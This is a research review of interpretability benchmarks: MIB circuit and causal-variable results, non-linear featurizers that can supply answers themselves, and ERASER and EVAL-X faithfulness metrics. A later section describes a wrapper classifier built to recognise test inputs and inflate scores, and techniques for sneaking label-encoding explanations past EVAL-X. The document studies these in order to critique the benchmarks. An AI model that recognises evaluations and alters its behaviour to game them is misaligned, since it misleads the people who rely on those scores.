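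The rules allowed partial entries, and participants left many cells of the results tables empty. Arad and colleagues warn against assuming that the missing methods were too computationally demanding to run, since a team might have lacked memory or run out of time before the deadline. In the causal-variable track, neither featurizer has a score for Gemma-2, and nobody submitted results for indirect object identification or the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

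Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe the entry with the highest average CPR in their comparison. Researchers can score an edge directly by patching it and seeing what changes, but this takes a separate run of the model for every edge. They therefore use gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once. Mondorf and colleagues expected different estimates to be biased towards different parts of the model, so that combining them would be more reliable.

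They tried three combinations. The parallel ensemble averages three gradient-based estimates. The sequential ensemble uses one of these estimates as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges can be removed from the model. The hybrid ensemble averages all three estimates with the edge-pruning result.

The team submitted results for the three mandatory combinations of model and task, which involve only the two smallest ordinary models. The table compares the team's scores on the private test set with those of the gradient-based baseline that Mueller and colleagues had found best overall.

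| Metric and method | GPT-2 Small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPR, baseline | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| CPR, parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| CPR, sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| CPR, hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| CMD, baseline | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CMD, hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

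The hybrid ensemble raised the average CPR by 0.24, and about three quarters of this gain came from GPT-2 Small. It didn't lower the average CMD, and on indirect object identification its CMD was slightly worse than the baseline's for both models. The ensemble found circuits that perform the task better, but there is little sign that it described the models more accurately.

One would expect this because the team tuned its method to minimise CMD minus CPR on the validation set. In the team's results, CMD varies by hundredths and CPR by tenths, so the tuning mostly maximised CPR. That is legitimate in a competition that ranks by CPR, but it pushes the method towards circuits that outperform the model.

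Mondorf and colleagues make some claims that are stronger than their table supports. They write that the parallel ensemble provides "consistent improvements over the baseline". On the private set, the ensemble's average CPR equals the baseline's, its multiple-choice score is much lower, and its CMD is no better on any of the three combinations of model and task. They conclude that ensembling can "consistently and robustly enhance performance" on interpretability benchmarks. Their evidence comes from those three combinations on one benchmark, and they write in their limitations section that it is unclear whether the approach would generalise further.

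### Private entries next to public baselines

Measuring a gain properly requires scoring the new method and the baseline on the same data. Arad and colleagues state that their results are on the private test set. But the baseline rows in their circuit tables match the standard results in the benchmark paper and differ from those it labels as private. The entries' scores do appear to come from the private set, since they match the private scores that Mondorf and colleagues report. The tables therefore seem to compare entries on private data with baselines on public data. The ACL Anthology, the field's publication archive, lists no correction to the paper by Arad and colleagues.

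The effect is easiest to see in CPR for indirect object identification. The next table shows, for each model, how the hybrid ensemble's lead over the strongest baseline depends on which data the two scores come from.

| Data used for the two scores | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble on private data, baseline as printed in the findings paper | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Both on private data | +0.04 | +0.15 |
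| Both on public data | −0.07 | +0.20 |

For GPT-2 Small, the ensemble scored 2.43 on private data. The findings paper reports 2.30 for the strongest baseline, but the benchmark paper reports 2.39 for that baseline on private data, which removes about two thirds of the lead. On public data, the ensemble scored 2.23, below the baseline, though Mondorf and colleagues advise caution about their public scores because they could not precisely reproduce the published baselines. The improvement on Qwen-2.5 looks real in all three comparisons, but on GPT-2 Small the ensemble and the best existing method are about equal.

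The choice of baseline made an even larger difference. Mondorf and colleagues compared their ensemble with the best overall method, which scored 1.89 on GPT-2 Small, so their lead on that model was 0.54. Their lead over the best method for GPT-2 Small was 0.04. The best overall method is a defensible baseline because a researcher could apply that single method everywhere. But to judge whether the ensemble finds better circuits in GPT-2 Small than earlier methods did, a reader needs the second comparison.

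The multiple-choice results for Qwen-2.5 contain another discrepancy. Mondorf and colleagues report a private CPR of 1.15 for their baseline, while the benchmark paper reports 1.61 for the same method. If 1.61 is correct, the hybrid ensemble's score of 1.19 is well below the baseline, and its average lead across the three combinations falls from 0.24 to 0.09. The two papers may have used different versions of the data or code. Their baseline scores differ by 0.46, far more than the ensemble's reported gain of 0.04 on that task.

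None of this suggests that the team had overfit to the public test set. Overfitting would normally lower its score on new names and templates, but the hybrid ensemble's CPR rose from 2.23 to 2.43 on GPT-2 Small and from 1.83 to 1.88 on Qwen-2.5. The baselines' scores rose too. A high CPR is apparently a little easier to get on the private examples, which is why an entry scored on them looks too good next to a baseline scored on the public ones.

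### An unexplained drop on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge

The benchmark paper's baselines show a much larger gap between public and private data. On the Challenge set of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge with Llama-3.1, several of them have a CPR between 0.8 and 0.98 on the public data but only about 0.3 on the private data. This is close to the 0.25 that circuits would get if they recovered none of the model's performance at any size up to 50%. Yet the CMD of the same methods hardly changes.

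The CMD scores make it doubtful that overfitting explains this pattern, although it looks like a severe case. If the methods had picked out edges that mattered only for the public questions, we would expect their circuits to resemble the model less on the private questions, which should have raised CMD. This argument isn't conclusive because the two metrics seem to use different circuits. A mistake in one of the calculations would also fit the pattern. The project's account on the hosting platform Hugging Face, mib-bench, lists a change to the leaderboard's submission code described as a fix for AI2 Reasoning Challenge submissions. The description doesn't explain what was wrong or whether the problem affected any published scores.

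Rerunning the baselines on both sets with the same code would probably settle the matter. Until then, a high CPR on this task is weak evidence for any method, and the low scores on the private set are weak evidence against the baselines.

### Later uses of the circuit track

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and researchers have kept using the benchmark to test new methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a test of RelP, an attribution method that scores edges with a modified version of the model's gradients. On Llama-3.1, RelP's average CMD over three random seeds was the best on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two.

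This evidence is better than the competition's in two respects. It covers a larger model on more tasks, and it uses CMD, which is the more appropriate metric for a claim about how the model works. However, the paper took the older methods' scores from the benchmark paper instead of rerunning them. Mondorf and colleagues had trouble reproducing the published baselines, so a small lead over copied scores could come from a difference in set-up. Such a lead would be more convincing if the same researchers had run both methods in the same way.

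*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that the whole track tests only where a circuit is. Two teams could submit identical edges, disagree about what those edges compute, and receive the same score. The paper therefore proposes a separate benchmark for explanations of what a circuit's parts do. It builds on InterpBench, the project that produced the model with a known circuit used by Mueller and colleagues.

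This limits what a team can claim after winning the circuit track. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour may only need to know where the relevant edges are. But predicting how the model will behave in a new situation usually requires knowing what the edges do, and a perfect CMD wouldn't provide that.

### How the causal-variable track tests a featurizer

The causal-variable track starts with a simple hypothesis about the steps a model takes. For addition, the hypothesis might be that the model adds the units, computes whether to carry a 1, and then adds the tens. The carry is a causal variable in this hypothesis, and a participant has to find where the model stores it.

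The test is called an interchange intervention. Suppose the model is adding 24 + 13, where nothing carries, and the researcher also runs it on 58 + 36, where a 1 carries. The test then has four steps:

1. The featurizer converts an internal vector from each run into its new coordinates.
2. The researcher copies the coordinates that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first, and leaves the others alone.
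3. The featurizer converts the altered coordinates back into an ordinary internal vector, and the model finishes its calculation.
4. The researcher compares the model's answer with the one that the hypothesis predicts. With a carried 1 added to its tens, 24 + 13 should give 47.

If the model still answers 37, the copied coordinates probably don't hold the carry. If it answers 94, they hold too much, because copying them transferred the whole second sum. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

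Mueller and colleagues compared several ways to choose the coordinates. Distributed alignment search uses labelled examples to learn a rotation of the internal vector, so that a few new coordinates hold the variable. Other methods keep a fixed set of coordinates and learn only which to copy. These coordinates can be the raw dimensions of the vector (which Mueller and colleagues call neurons), its principal components (the directions in which it varies most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest baseline copies the full vector.

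### Sparse autoencoders and raw neurons

Distributed alignment search generally did best. More surprisingly, sparse autoencoder features were no better than raw neurons. Researchers had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders because they expected each neuron to take part in many unrelated concepts, which would make individual neurons a poor unit of analysis.

The findings paper reports average scores for raw neurons and sparse autoencoder features on 12 combinations of model and variable. Raw neurons have the higher average in all 12, by 1 to 12 points. When each method is scored only at its best layer, the features are ahead in three cases, all with Gemma-2 and all by one point. Mueller and colleagues mention one of these, the continent of a city, as the exception to their finding. They add that the features' performance varied a lot, sometimes close to that of the best methods and sometimes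 close to that of the worst.

The comparison is fair because in both cases the method learns from labelled examples which coordinates to copy, and only the coordinates differ. The result is evidence against the claim that sparse autoencoders generally make a model's variables easier to isolate.

Concluding that sparse autoencoders don't work would also be an overclaim. The benchmark tested particular autoencoders on a few variables, and an autoencoder trained without labels may have no feature for something as specific as a carried 1. The raw-neuron method can choose any combination of neurons that works, so its success doesn't show that single neurons have clear meanings. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for, which this track doesn't test because the organisers specify the variables in advance.

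### Average layer or best layer

A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and a featurizer can do well at one layer and badly at another. The benchmark therefore reports both the average score across layers and the score at the best layer. In the multiple-choice task with Gemma-2, ranking the featurizers by average score almost reverses their ranking by best-layer score. The table below gives the accuracies, in percent, for the variable that holds the model's final answer.

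| Coordinates copied | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation (distributed alignment search) | 95 | 97 |
| Selected raw neurons | 84 | 99 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 73 | 90 |
| Full vector, no featurizer | 61 | 100 |
| Selected principal components | 57 | 96 |

Copying the full vector comes fourth by average and first by best layer, where it gets a perfect score. It does so because the model has already computed its answer by the later layers, so copying everything from another run copies that run's answer too. This shows that the answer is somewhere in the vector, but it doesn't isolate the answer from anything else the vector holds. A best-layer accuracy of 97% for a new featurizer would sound impressive if a paper reported only that number, even though a method that finds nothing specific can reach 100%.

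The same thing happens with the other models. At its best layer, the full vector ties with distributed alignment search at 100% on Llama-3.1 and beats it by 99% to 95% on Qwen-2.5. But copying the full vector works less well for some variables. For the variable that records which position in the list holds the right option, training clearly helps: distributed alignment search reaches 93% on Gemma-2 at its best layer, against 77% for the full vector.

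A second problem with best-layer scores is that the layer is chosen by its test score. A model has dozens of layers, and the highest of dozens of noisy scores tends to be too high, especially on a set of 50 items. Neighbouring layers behave similarly, so the inflation is smaller than it would be for independent methods. A researcher could avoid it by using the validation set to choose the layer.

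Averaging accuracy over layers can penalize a method for a correct result. If the model hasn't yet computed a variable in its early layers, a sound method should fail to find it there, which lowers the method's average. A method that appears to find the variable at every layer gets a higher average, even if the variable is absent from some of them. The most informative report would give the accuracy at every layer, for both the featurizer and the full vector.

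## The 2025 non-linear featurizer: a high score that may not describe the model

Hirlimann, Liu and colleagues (2025), the only team to enter the causal-variable track, added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search, generally the strongest baseline. This raised its average score on RAVEL by 9 to 12 percentage points, far more than chance would explain with 1,000 test items. But their featurizers may not describe the model any better, because a flexible enough featurizer can get a perfect score by supplying the answers itself.

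### How distributed alignment search works

A model may spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose it stores a number as the sum of two neurons, whose values are 3 and 1 in one run and 6 and 2 in another. To transfer the number from the second run to the first, a researcher must change the first run's sum from 4 to 8. Copying only the first neuron gives 6 + 1 = 7, and copying only the second gives 3 + 2 = 5. But if the researcher describes the two neurons by their sum and their difference, the sum becomes a single coordinate. Copying the sum and keeping the first run's difference of 2 gives neuron values of 5 and 3, which add up to 8.

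Replacing two neurons with their sum and difference rotates the axes by 45 degrees (and rescales them). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generalised this idea to vectors of any length. Earlier methods had to test possible matches between variables and groups of neurons one by one. Distributed alignment search instead learns the rotation by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train neural networks.

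The researcher first decides how many coordinates, *k*, should hold the variable. If *h* is the internal vector in the run to be changed and *h′* is the vector from the other run, copying those coordinates gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R_k^{\top} R_k\,(h' - h)$$

where *R<sub>k</sub>* contains the *k* rows of the rotation matrix that define the copied coordinates. The vector changes along those *k* directions and stays the same along all others. Over many pairs of inputs, training adjusts the rotation to make the answers that the hypothesis predicts more likely, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

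A rotation can only find variables that the model stores along straight directions. Researchers have found variables stored in other ways, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) argues for reversible non-linear maps for this reason. Hirlimann and colleagues therefore had a sensible motive for trying a more flexible featurizer.

### What the 2025 entry added

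The simpler of their two featurizers passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The other also mixes the coordinates in a small neural network, but only during training. The table shows the results Arad and colleagues report for Llama-3.1, in percent, with the score at the best layer in brackets. A dash means there is no score.

| Variable | Distributed alignment search | With tanh | With tanh and small network |
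|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carried 1 in addition | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Multiple choice: the answer itself | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |

The large gains are all on RAVEL. The tanh version gained nothing on the carried 1, and the multiple-choice gains are small given that the test set has only 50 items.

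Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear featurizers might find features that aren't in the model, and they ask for more controls to rule out that the featurizer is "learning the causal variable itself". They leave this warning out of their abstract, which reports "significant gains in causal variable localization".

It is also unclear how flexible the two featurizers were when the organisers scored them. If tanh acts on each coordinate separately and the featurizer undoes it exactly, the tanh does not change the result of the swap. Suppose a coordinate is 0.5 in one run and 1.2 in the other. The researcher can copy the 1.2 directly, or copy tanh(1.2) ≈ 0.83 and then undo the tanh, and the coordinate becomes 1.2 either way. BlackboxNLP required featurizers to be invertible, so for the same rotation, the tanh version should have scored the same as ordinary distributed alignment search.

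The gain must then have another source. The featurizer may not undo the tanh exactly, since large values all map close to 1 and rounding can make them indistinguishable. The team may also have used better training settings or copied a different number of coordinates. In the abstract, they credit "low-dimensional and non-linear projections", which fits a change in the number of coordinates. If the small network was absent at scoring, the second featurizer may have been no more flexible than the first, and their RAVEL scores are almost identical.

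If so, the organisers' worry about flexible featurizers applies less to this entry than it seems to. But the result would then be about how to train a rotation, and wouldn't show that Llama-3.1 stores facts about cities non-linearly.

### How a flexible featurizer can match any algorithm

The organisers based their warning on a theorem by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. It concerns featurizers that can be any reversible function, and it makes five assumptions:

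1. The possible inputs can be numbered one after another, as finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same internal vector at any layer.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, there is some internal vector that makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
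5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has a featurizer that gives it a perfect score on the network, even if the network works in a completely different way.

The proof constructs such a featurizer. In the benchmark's addition example, the researcher copies the carry from 58 + 36 into 24 + 13, and the hypothesis predicts 47.

The internal vector identifies the input (the second assumption), and there are few enough inputs that a single real number can identify each one (the first). The featurizer can therefore choose coordinates that each identify the whole sum. The coordinate that supposedly holds the carry then holds "58 + 36", and the others hold "24 + 13".

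After the swap, the coordinates contain both sums, which are enough to calculate the hypothesis's prediction, 47. By the third assumption, some internal vector makes the network answer 47, and the featurizer can convert the swapped coordinates into that vector. Each answer has infinitely many such vectors, so the featurizer never has to reuse one and stays reversible. In a run without a swap, it returns the original vector, and by the fifth assumption the network correctly answers 37.

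The fourth assumption lets the proof repeat this layer by layer for algorithms with several variables. The featurizer works like an enormous lookup table. It gets a perfect score even if the network never computes a carry, because the network only has to output the answer it receives.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if one ignores rounding, the second almost always holds for untrained transformers, the type of network behind language models. The third can fail in models that cannot produce some words, but this seems rare in practice.

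The bigger limitation is that the theorem only shows that such a featurizer exists. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting, and the proof doesn't imply that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. The theorem also doesn't cover rotations, which can't rearrange vectors so freely.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested what featurizers learn in practice. They compared rotations with reversible neural networks, whose size they could vary.

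In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. The largest featurizer scored over 80% on an untrained network, where guessing would give 50%.

They then used the Mary-and-John task on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The hypothesised variable was the order of the names, which determines whether the first or the second name is the right answer. The non-linear featurizers scored close to 100% on untrained models of every size, including sizes that can't do the task even after training. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The featurizers can score this high on untrained models because the score covers only runs with a swap, in which the featurizer can supply the right answer.

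The most direct evidence comes from small networks that Sutter and colleagues had trained to use a known algorithm. The networks had to combine three yes/no comparisons, A, B and C. Two algorithms for this task always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. One computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "A or C", then checks whether that and B are both true.

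With a rotation, the algorithm that the network had learned scored nearly 100%, and the other algorithm scored about 75% or 65%, depending on which one the network had learned. With a more flexible, non-linear featurizer, both scored nearly 100%, so the scores no longer distinguished the correct explanation from the wrong one.

The non-linear featurizers didn't always succeed. In the equality task, they stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first vector and does everything else in one step, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the featurizers' limited size. The claim that "any algorithm can be matched to any network" is therefore about unlimited featurizers, and overstates what the trained ones did.

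### The same problem with probes

Interpretability researchers had already faced a similar problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal vectors. If a probe succeeds, the network may represent the property, or the probe may have learned to compute it from other information in the vectors.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to tell these cases apart. A researcher gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels are unrelated to anything the network learned, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it does almost as well on the random labels as on the real property, its accuracy on the real property is weak evidence about the network.

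A flexible featurizer can work out the answer itself and then make the model output it, because it writes a new vector into the model. Interventions can therefore still have this problem, though many researchers hoped they would solve it because a successful swap changes what the model does, while a probe only reads the model's activations.

A control task for RAVEL could assign each city a random country, such as Peru for Paris. The researcher would train the featurizer so that copying the country from a prompt about Paris into one about Tokyo makes the model answer "Peru". Llama-3.1 has no reason to connect Paris with Peru, so a high score would have to come from the featurizer. The test would need new prompts about the same cities, since nobody could predict a new city's random country.

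Sutter and colleagues say that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied Hewitt and Liang's method to this kind of intervention in 2024, so the idea was available before the competition.

### Why a private test set does not catch this

A private test set doesn't help if the featurizer has learned something that also works on new examples of the same kind.

This happened in the Mary-and-John experiment. The training and test data shared names but no sentences, and the featurizers still scored close to 100% on untrained models. Keeping the test sentences secret or limiting the number of submissions would not have changed this.

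When Sutter and colleagues trained featurizers on one set of names and tested them on another, even the complex ones failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. On the trained version, the non-linear featurizer still scored 100%, and the rotation did reasonably well. The featurizers for the untrained model had apparently relied on the particular names used to train them.

The benchmark's private Mary-and-John set uses new names, so it could have provided a similar check, but Hirlimann and colleagues didn't enter that task. Their large gains are on RAVEL, and Arad and colleagues don't report separate scores for cities that were absent from training.

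But testing on new inputs doesn't always expose the problem. In the equality task, the inputs were random decimals, so practically every test input was new, and the featurizer still scored over 80% on an untrained network. It must have learned a fairly general way to compare vectors, helped by over a million training examples. A featurizer that transfers to new inputs has learned a general rule, but the model may not use it.

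### Limiting the featurizer and testing it on random networks

The simplest safeguard is to allow only rotations. In the experiments with known algorithms, this restriction was enough to distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one. On Pythia, rotations scored close to 100% only after the model had learned the task.

However, rotations can also mislead. In some cases their scores exceeded the model's accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues think this suggests that even a rotation can partly learn the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the hypothesised variable. More flexible maps made this more likely. In one grammar task, a map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

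Restricting the featurizer also means missing any variable the model stores non-linearly. *Parasite Features* recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail. That is reasonable when researchers are looking for new hypotheses, but a high score from a flexible map needs more checking before it counts as evidence for a hypothesis.

Nobody has a principled rule for how flexible a featurizer should be, so researchers could report scores for several sizes instead of one. On Pythia, the largest featurizer scored close to 100% throughout training, while smaller ones reached that level only later. The smallest size that succeeds is therefore more informative than the best score.

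Another safeguard is to train the same featurizer on a copy of the model with random weights. If it scores equally well there, the score is no evidence that the trained model has learned the variable. Researchers can't simply subtract the random model's score, because the two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before, which would give a negative result. A low score on the random model doesn't prove that the trained model uses the hypothesised variable either, because training can make information easier to extract without making the model use that variable.

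Even a featurizer that passes all these checks may not show where the model keeps a variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states formally that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions need not determine which part of the network represents which variable. Locating a variable requires a separate argument that matches parts of the network to variables.

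Arad and colleagues report none of these controls for the 2025 entry. An even simpler comparison for the tanh featurizer would be to rerun ordinary distributed alignment search with the same number of copied coordinates and the same training settings. If that also reached 84% on continents, the gain would not come from the non-linear step.

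## ERASER and EVAL-X: scores raised without better explanations

Feature attributions for text usually highlight the words that supposedly mattered, and researchers score them by deleting words and measuring how the classifier's confidence changes. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised these scores without changing the highlights. They also showed that explanations that merely encode the answer can pass EVAL-X, a test designed to catch them. They did not show that anyone had inflated a published score in these ways, but their results make a high score much weaker evidence of a good explanation.

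### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, released a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. Highlights that agree with these marks look reasonable to people, but the classifier may have relied on something else. DeYoung and colleagues therefore added two metrics of faithfulness:

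$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Here *m*(*x*) is the classifier's confidence in its predicted label given the full text *x*. The highlighted words are *r*, and *x*∖*r* is the text without them.

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that "The plot dragged but the acting was superb" is a positive review, and the explanation highlights "superb". If the confidence falls to 35% without that word, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If the confidence is 80% with only that word, sufficiency is 0.10. Good highlights should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

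Many methods give every word an importance score instead of picking a fixed set of words. For these, the benchmark averages the metrics over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and includes random scores for comparison. One such method, LIME, estimates importance by deleting random words and fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency of 0.09, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for random scores.

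DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their metrics were the best ones, and they preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard" because they didn't want to privilege any one metric. They published the test sets partly because they considered the choice of metrics unsettled.

### Why deleting words causes trouble

Texts like "superb" or "The plot dragged but the acting was" are rare in the training data of a classifier trained on whole reviews, so researchers call them out of distribution. If the classifier's confidence drops on one of them, the cause may be the loss of evidence it relied on or the oddness of the text.

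Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this worry more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains a classifier to label single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank placeholder. The classifier never saw the placeholder in training, so its confidence on it depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. The word "superb" could therefore get different importance scores from two classifiers that learned exactly the same thing about it.

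Part of the score here comes from behaviour that the classifier did not learn from its data, although people expect an explanation to reflect what it learned. A developer can therefore change this behaviour without affecting the classifier's normal work.

### A classifier that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues exploited this freedom with a wrapper around an ordinary classifier, which they built in three steps:

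1. They trained a classifier and chose a highlighting method, which marked the top 10% of words in each text.
2. From each training text they made two shortened versions, one with only the highlights and one with only the remaining words. They trained a second network, the detector, to tell full texts from the two shortened kinds. For a shortened text, the detector also had to name the label that the classifier had predicted for the full one.
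3. They combined the two networks. When the detector recognises a full text, the classifier answers as usual. When it recognises highlights, the wrapper reports 100% confidence in the predicted label, and when it recognises the remaining words, it reports 0%.

In the example above, the wrapped classifier is still 90% confident about the full review, and the highlight is still "superb". But comprehensiveness rises from 0.55 to 0.90, and sufficiency improves from 0.10 to −0.10. No highlights could score better, because comprehensiveness minus sufficiency equals *m*(*r*) − *m*(*x*∖*r*), which cannot exceed 1.

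Both networks were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. The table shows the results for film reviews and for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so the table converts their figures back to the ERASER definition, in which lower is better.

| Dataset and highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after |
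|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention weights | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention weights | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of how well it predicts the labels, stayed at 92.4 on film reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ. It fell by up to 1.5 points on two other datasets, presumably because the detector sometimes mistook a full text for a shortened one.

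Sufficiency barely improved on film reviews. The classifier's confidence was already high when it was given only the highlights, and a detector error can hurt the score badly because the wrapper may then output 0% instead of 100%.

The wrapper also works with highlights that mean nothing. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, randomly chosen words reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 with the wrapper, while the best real method reached 0.31 without it. (The paper's average gains are less reliable than its individual results. Its figures for random highlights are identical on film reviews and BoolQ, and several rows for two other datasets also match, which suggests copying errors.)

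LIME itself probes the classifier with shortened texts, so running it on the wrapped classifier could produce different highlights. To keep the explanation unchanged, one would have to compute the highlights on the original classifier inside the wrapper.

A private test set would not prevent this either, because the detector also worked on test texts it had never seen.

### Highlights that encode the answer

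Some models have explanations built in. One network, the selector, picks a few words from the input, and a second network, the predictor, makes the prediction from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regarded the selected words as a faithful explanation by construction, because the predictor receives no other input.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the selector, because it reads the whole text, can predict the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it might select a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. If the selector and predictor train together, the predictor learns this code. The featurizers in the previous section could supply answers in a similar way.

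Jethani and colleagues trained an existing method, L2X, to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor then recognised 96.0% of the digits. The value of one pixel contains almost no information about the digit, so the selector must have encoded the digit in the pixel's position.

EVAL-X tests for this with a separate network, the evaluator, trained on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because features are hidden at random, regardless of the label, the evaluator can learn only from the visible values. Researchers then give it the selected features and measure how often it predicts the right label. On the single pixels chosen by L2X, it was right 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

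Jethani and colleagues also proposed an explanation method, REAL-X, whose accuracy on the digits fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X. That comparison favours REAL-X, because its predictor trains on randomly hidden inputs, as the evaluator does. Two radiologists provided better evidence by ranking four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best.

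### Getting past EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues tried to encode a label in an explanation without being detected. They ran a classifier on a film review to get its prediction, then highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of the predicted label, based on how often each word appeared under each label in the training data. These highlights depend on the classifier only through its prediction, so they cannot show how it reached that prediction.

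The evaluator was right 61.5% of the time with one highlighted word, 83.7% with 10, and 92.4% with 100, against 92.5% for the classifier. Jethani and colleagues had said that encoding should cause a sharp drop in accuracy, which Hsia and colleagues took to mean a drop of 10%. By that standard, EVAL-X detected the encoding with one word but narrowly missed it with 10.

The second trick was to query the evaluator directly. A participant with a copy of the evaluator can try the words of a review one by one and highlight any word that makes it predict the desired label. For participants without a copy, Hsia and colleagues trained four evaluators of their own and highlighted words by majority vote. This version needed about 50 words to escape detection.

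Highlighted words can predict the label, which is what EVAL-X measures, but a reader would take them for the classifier's reasons, and they may not be. Words typical of positive reviews, for instance, are arguably evidence that a review is positive even if the classifier didn't rely on them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give the example of a review which says that the writer's day was terrible but the movie was "not great". An explanation method might use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then highlight "terrible" because it is the more typical negative word, even though it describes the day.

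Puli and colleagues define an explanation as encoding the label if the choice of highlights gives information about the label beyond what the highlighted values give. They illustrate this with three random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. The label equals *a* with 90% probability if *c* is 1, and equals *b* with 90% probability if *c* is 0. One explanation highlights *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, but never highlights *c*, so a reader would not learn that *c* determines which bit matters.

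An evaluator given only *a* should predict that the label equals *a*, since this is true 70% of the time overall. But the explanation shows *a* only when *a* matters, so the prediction is right 90% of the time, which is the best an evaluator given all three bits could do. An explanation that always shows *c* scores 50%, even though it hides nothing about how its highlight was chosen.

Puli and colleagues prove that an encoding explanation cannot achieve the best possible EVAL-X score when the score is based on the evaluator's probabilities. With plain accuracy, an encoding explanation can tie for the best score, as the example shows. Even with probabilities, the guarantee is of little use if explanations must be short, because the best non-encoding explanation may be too long to qualify.

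Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for any information about the label that the choice of highlights adds. To test it, they asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge short invented reviews and list every word it had used. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the two adjectives, so the ending determined which adjective described the film. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the right adjective but left out the ending, and STRIPE-X flagged the explanations. However, estimating the penalty requires additional trained models, which can be wrong, and someone has to choose how much weight the penalty gets.

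### How ordinary tuning can have the same effect

Nobody would build the wrapper by accident. But researchers who simply try to improve their scores can end up exploiting the same weakness.

Hase and colleagues tested methods that search for the highlights with the best score. The simplest one, random search, tries many random sets of words for each text and keeps the set that scores best. It beat LIME on sufficiency (lower is better) in 9 of 10 comparisons. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, random search scored −0.02 and LIME scored 0.20.

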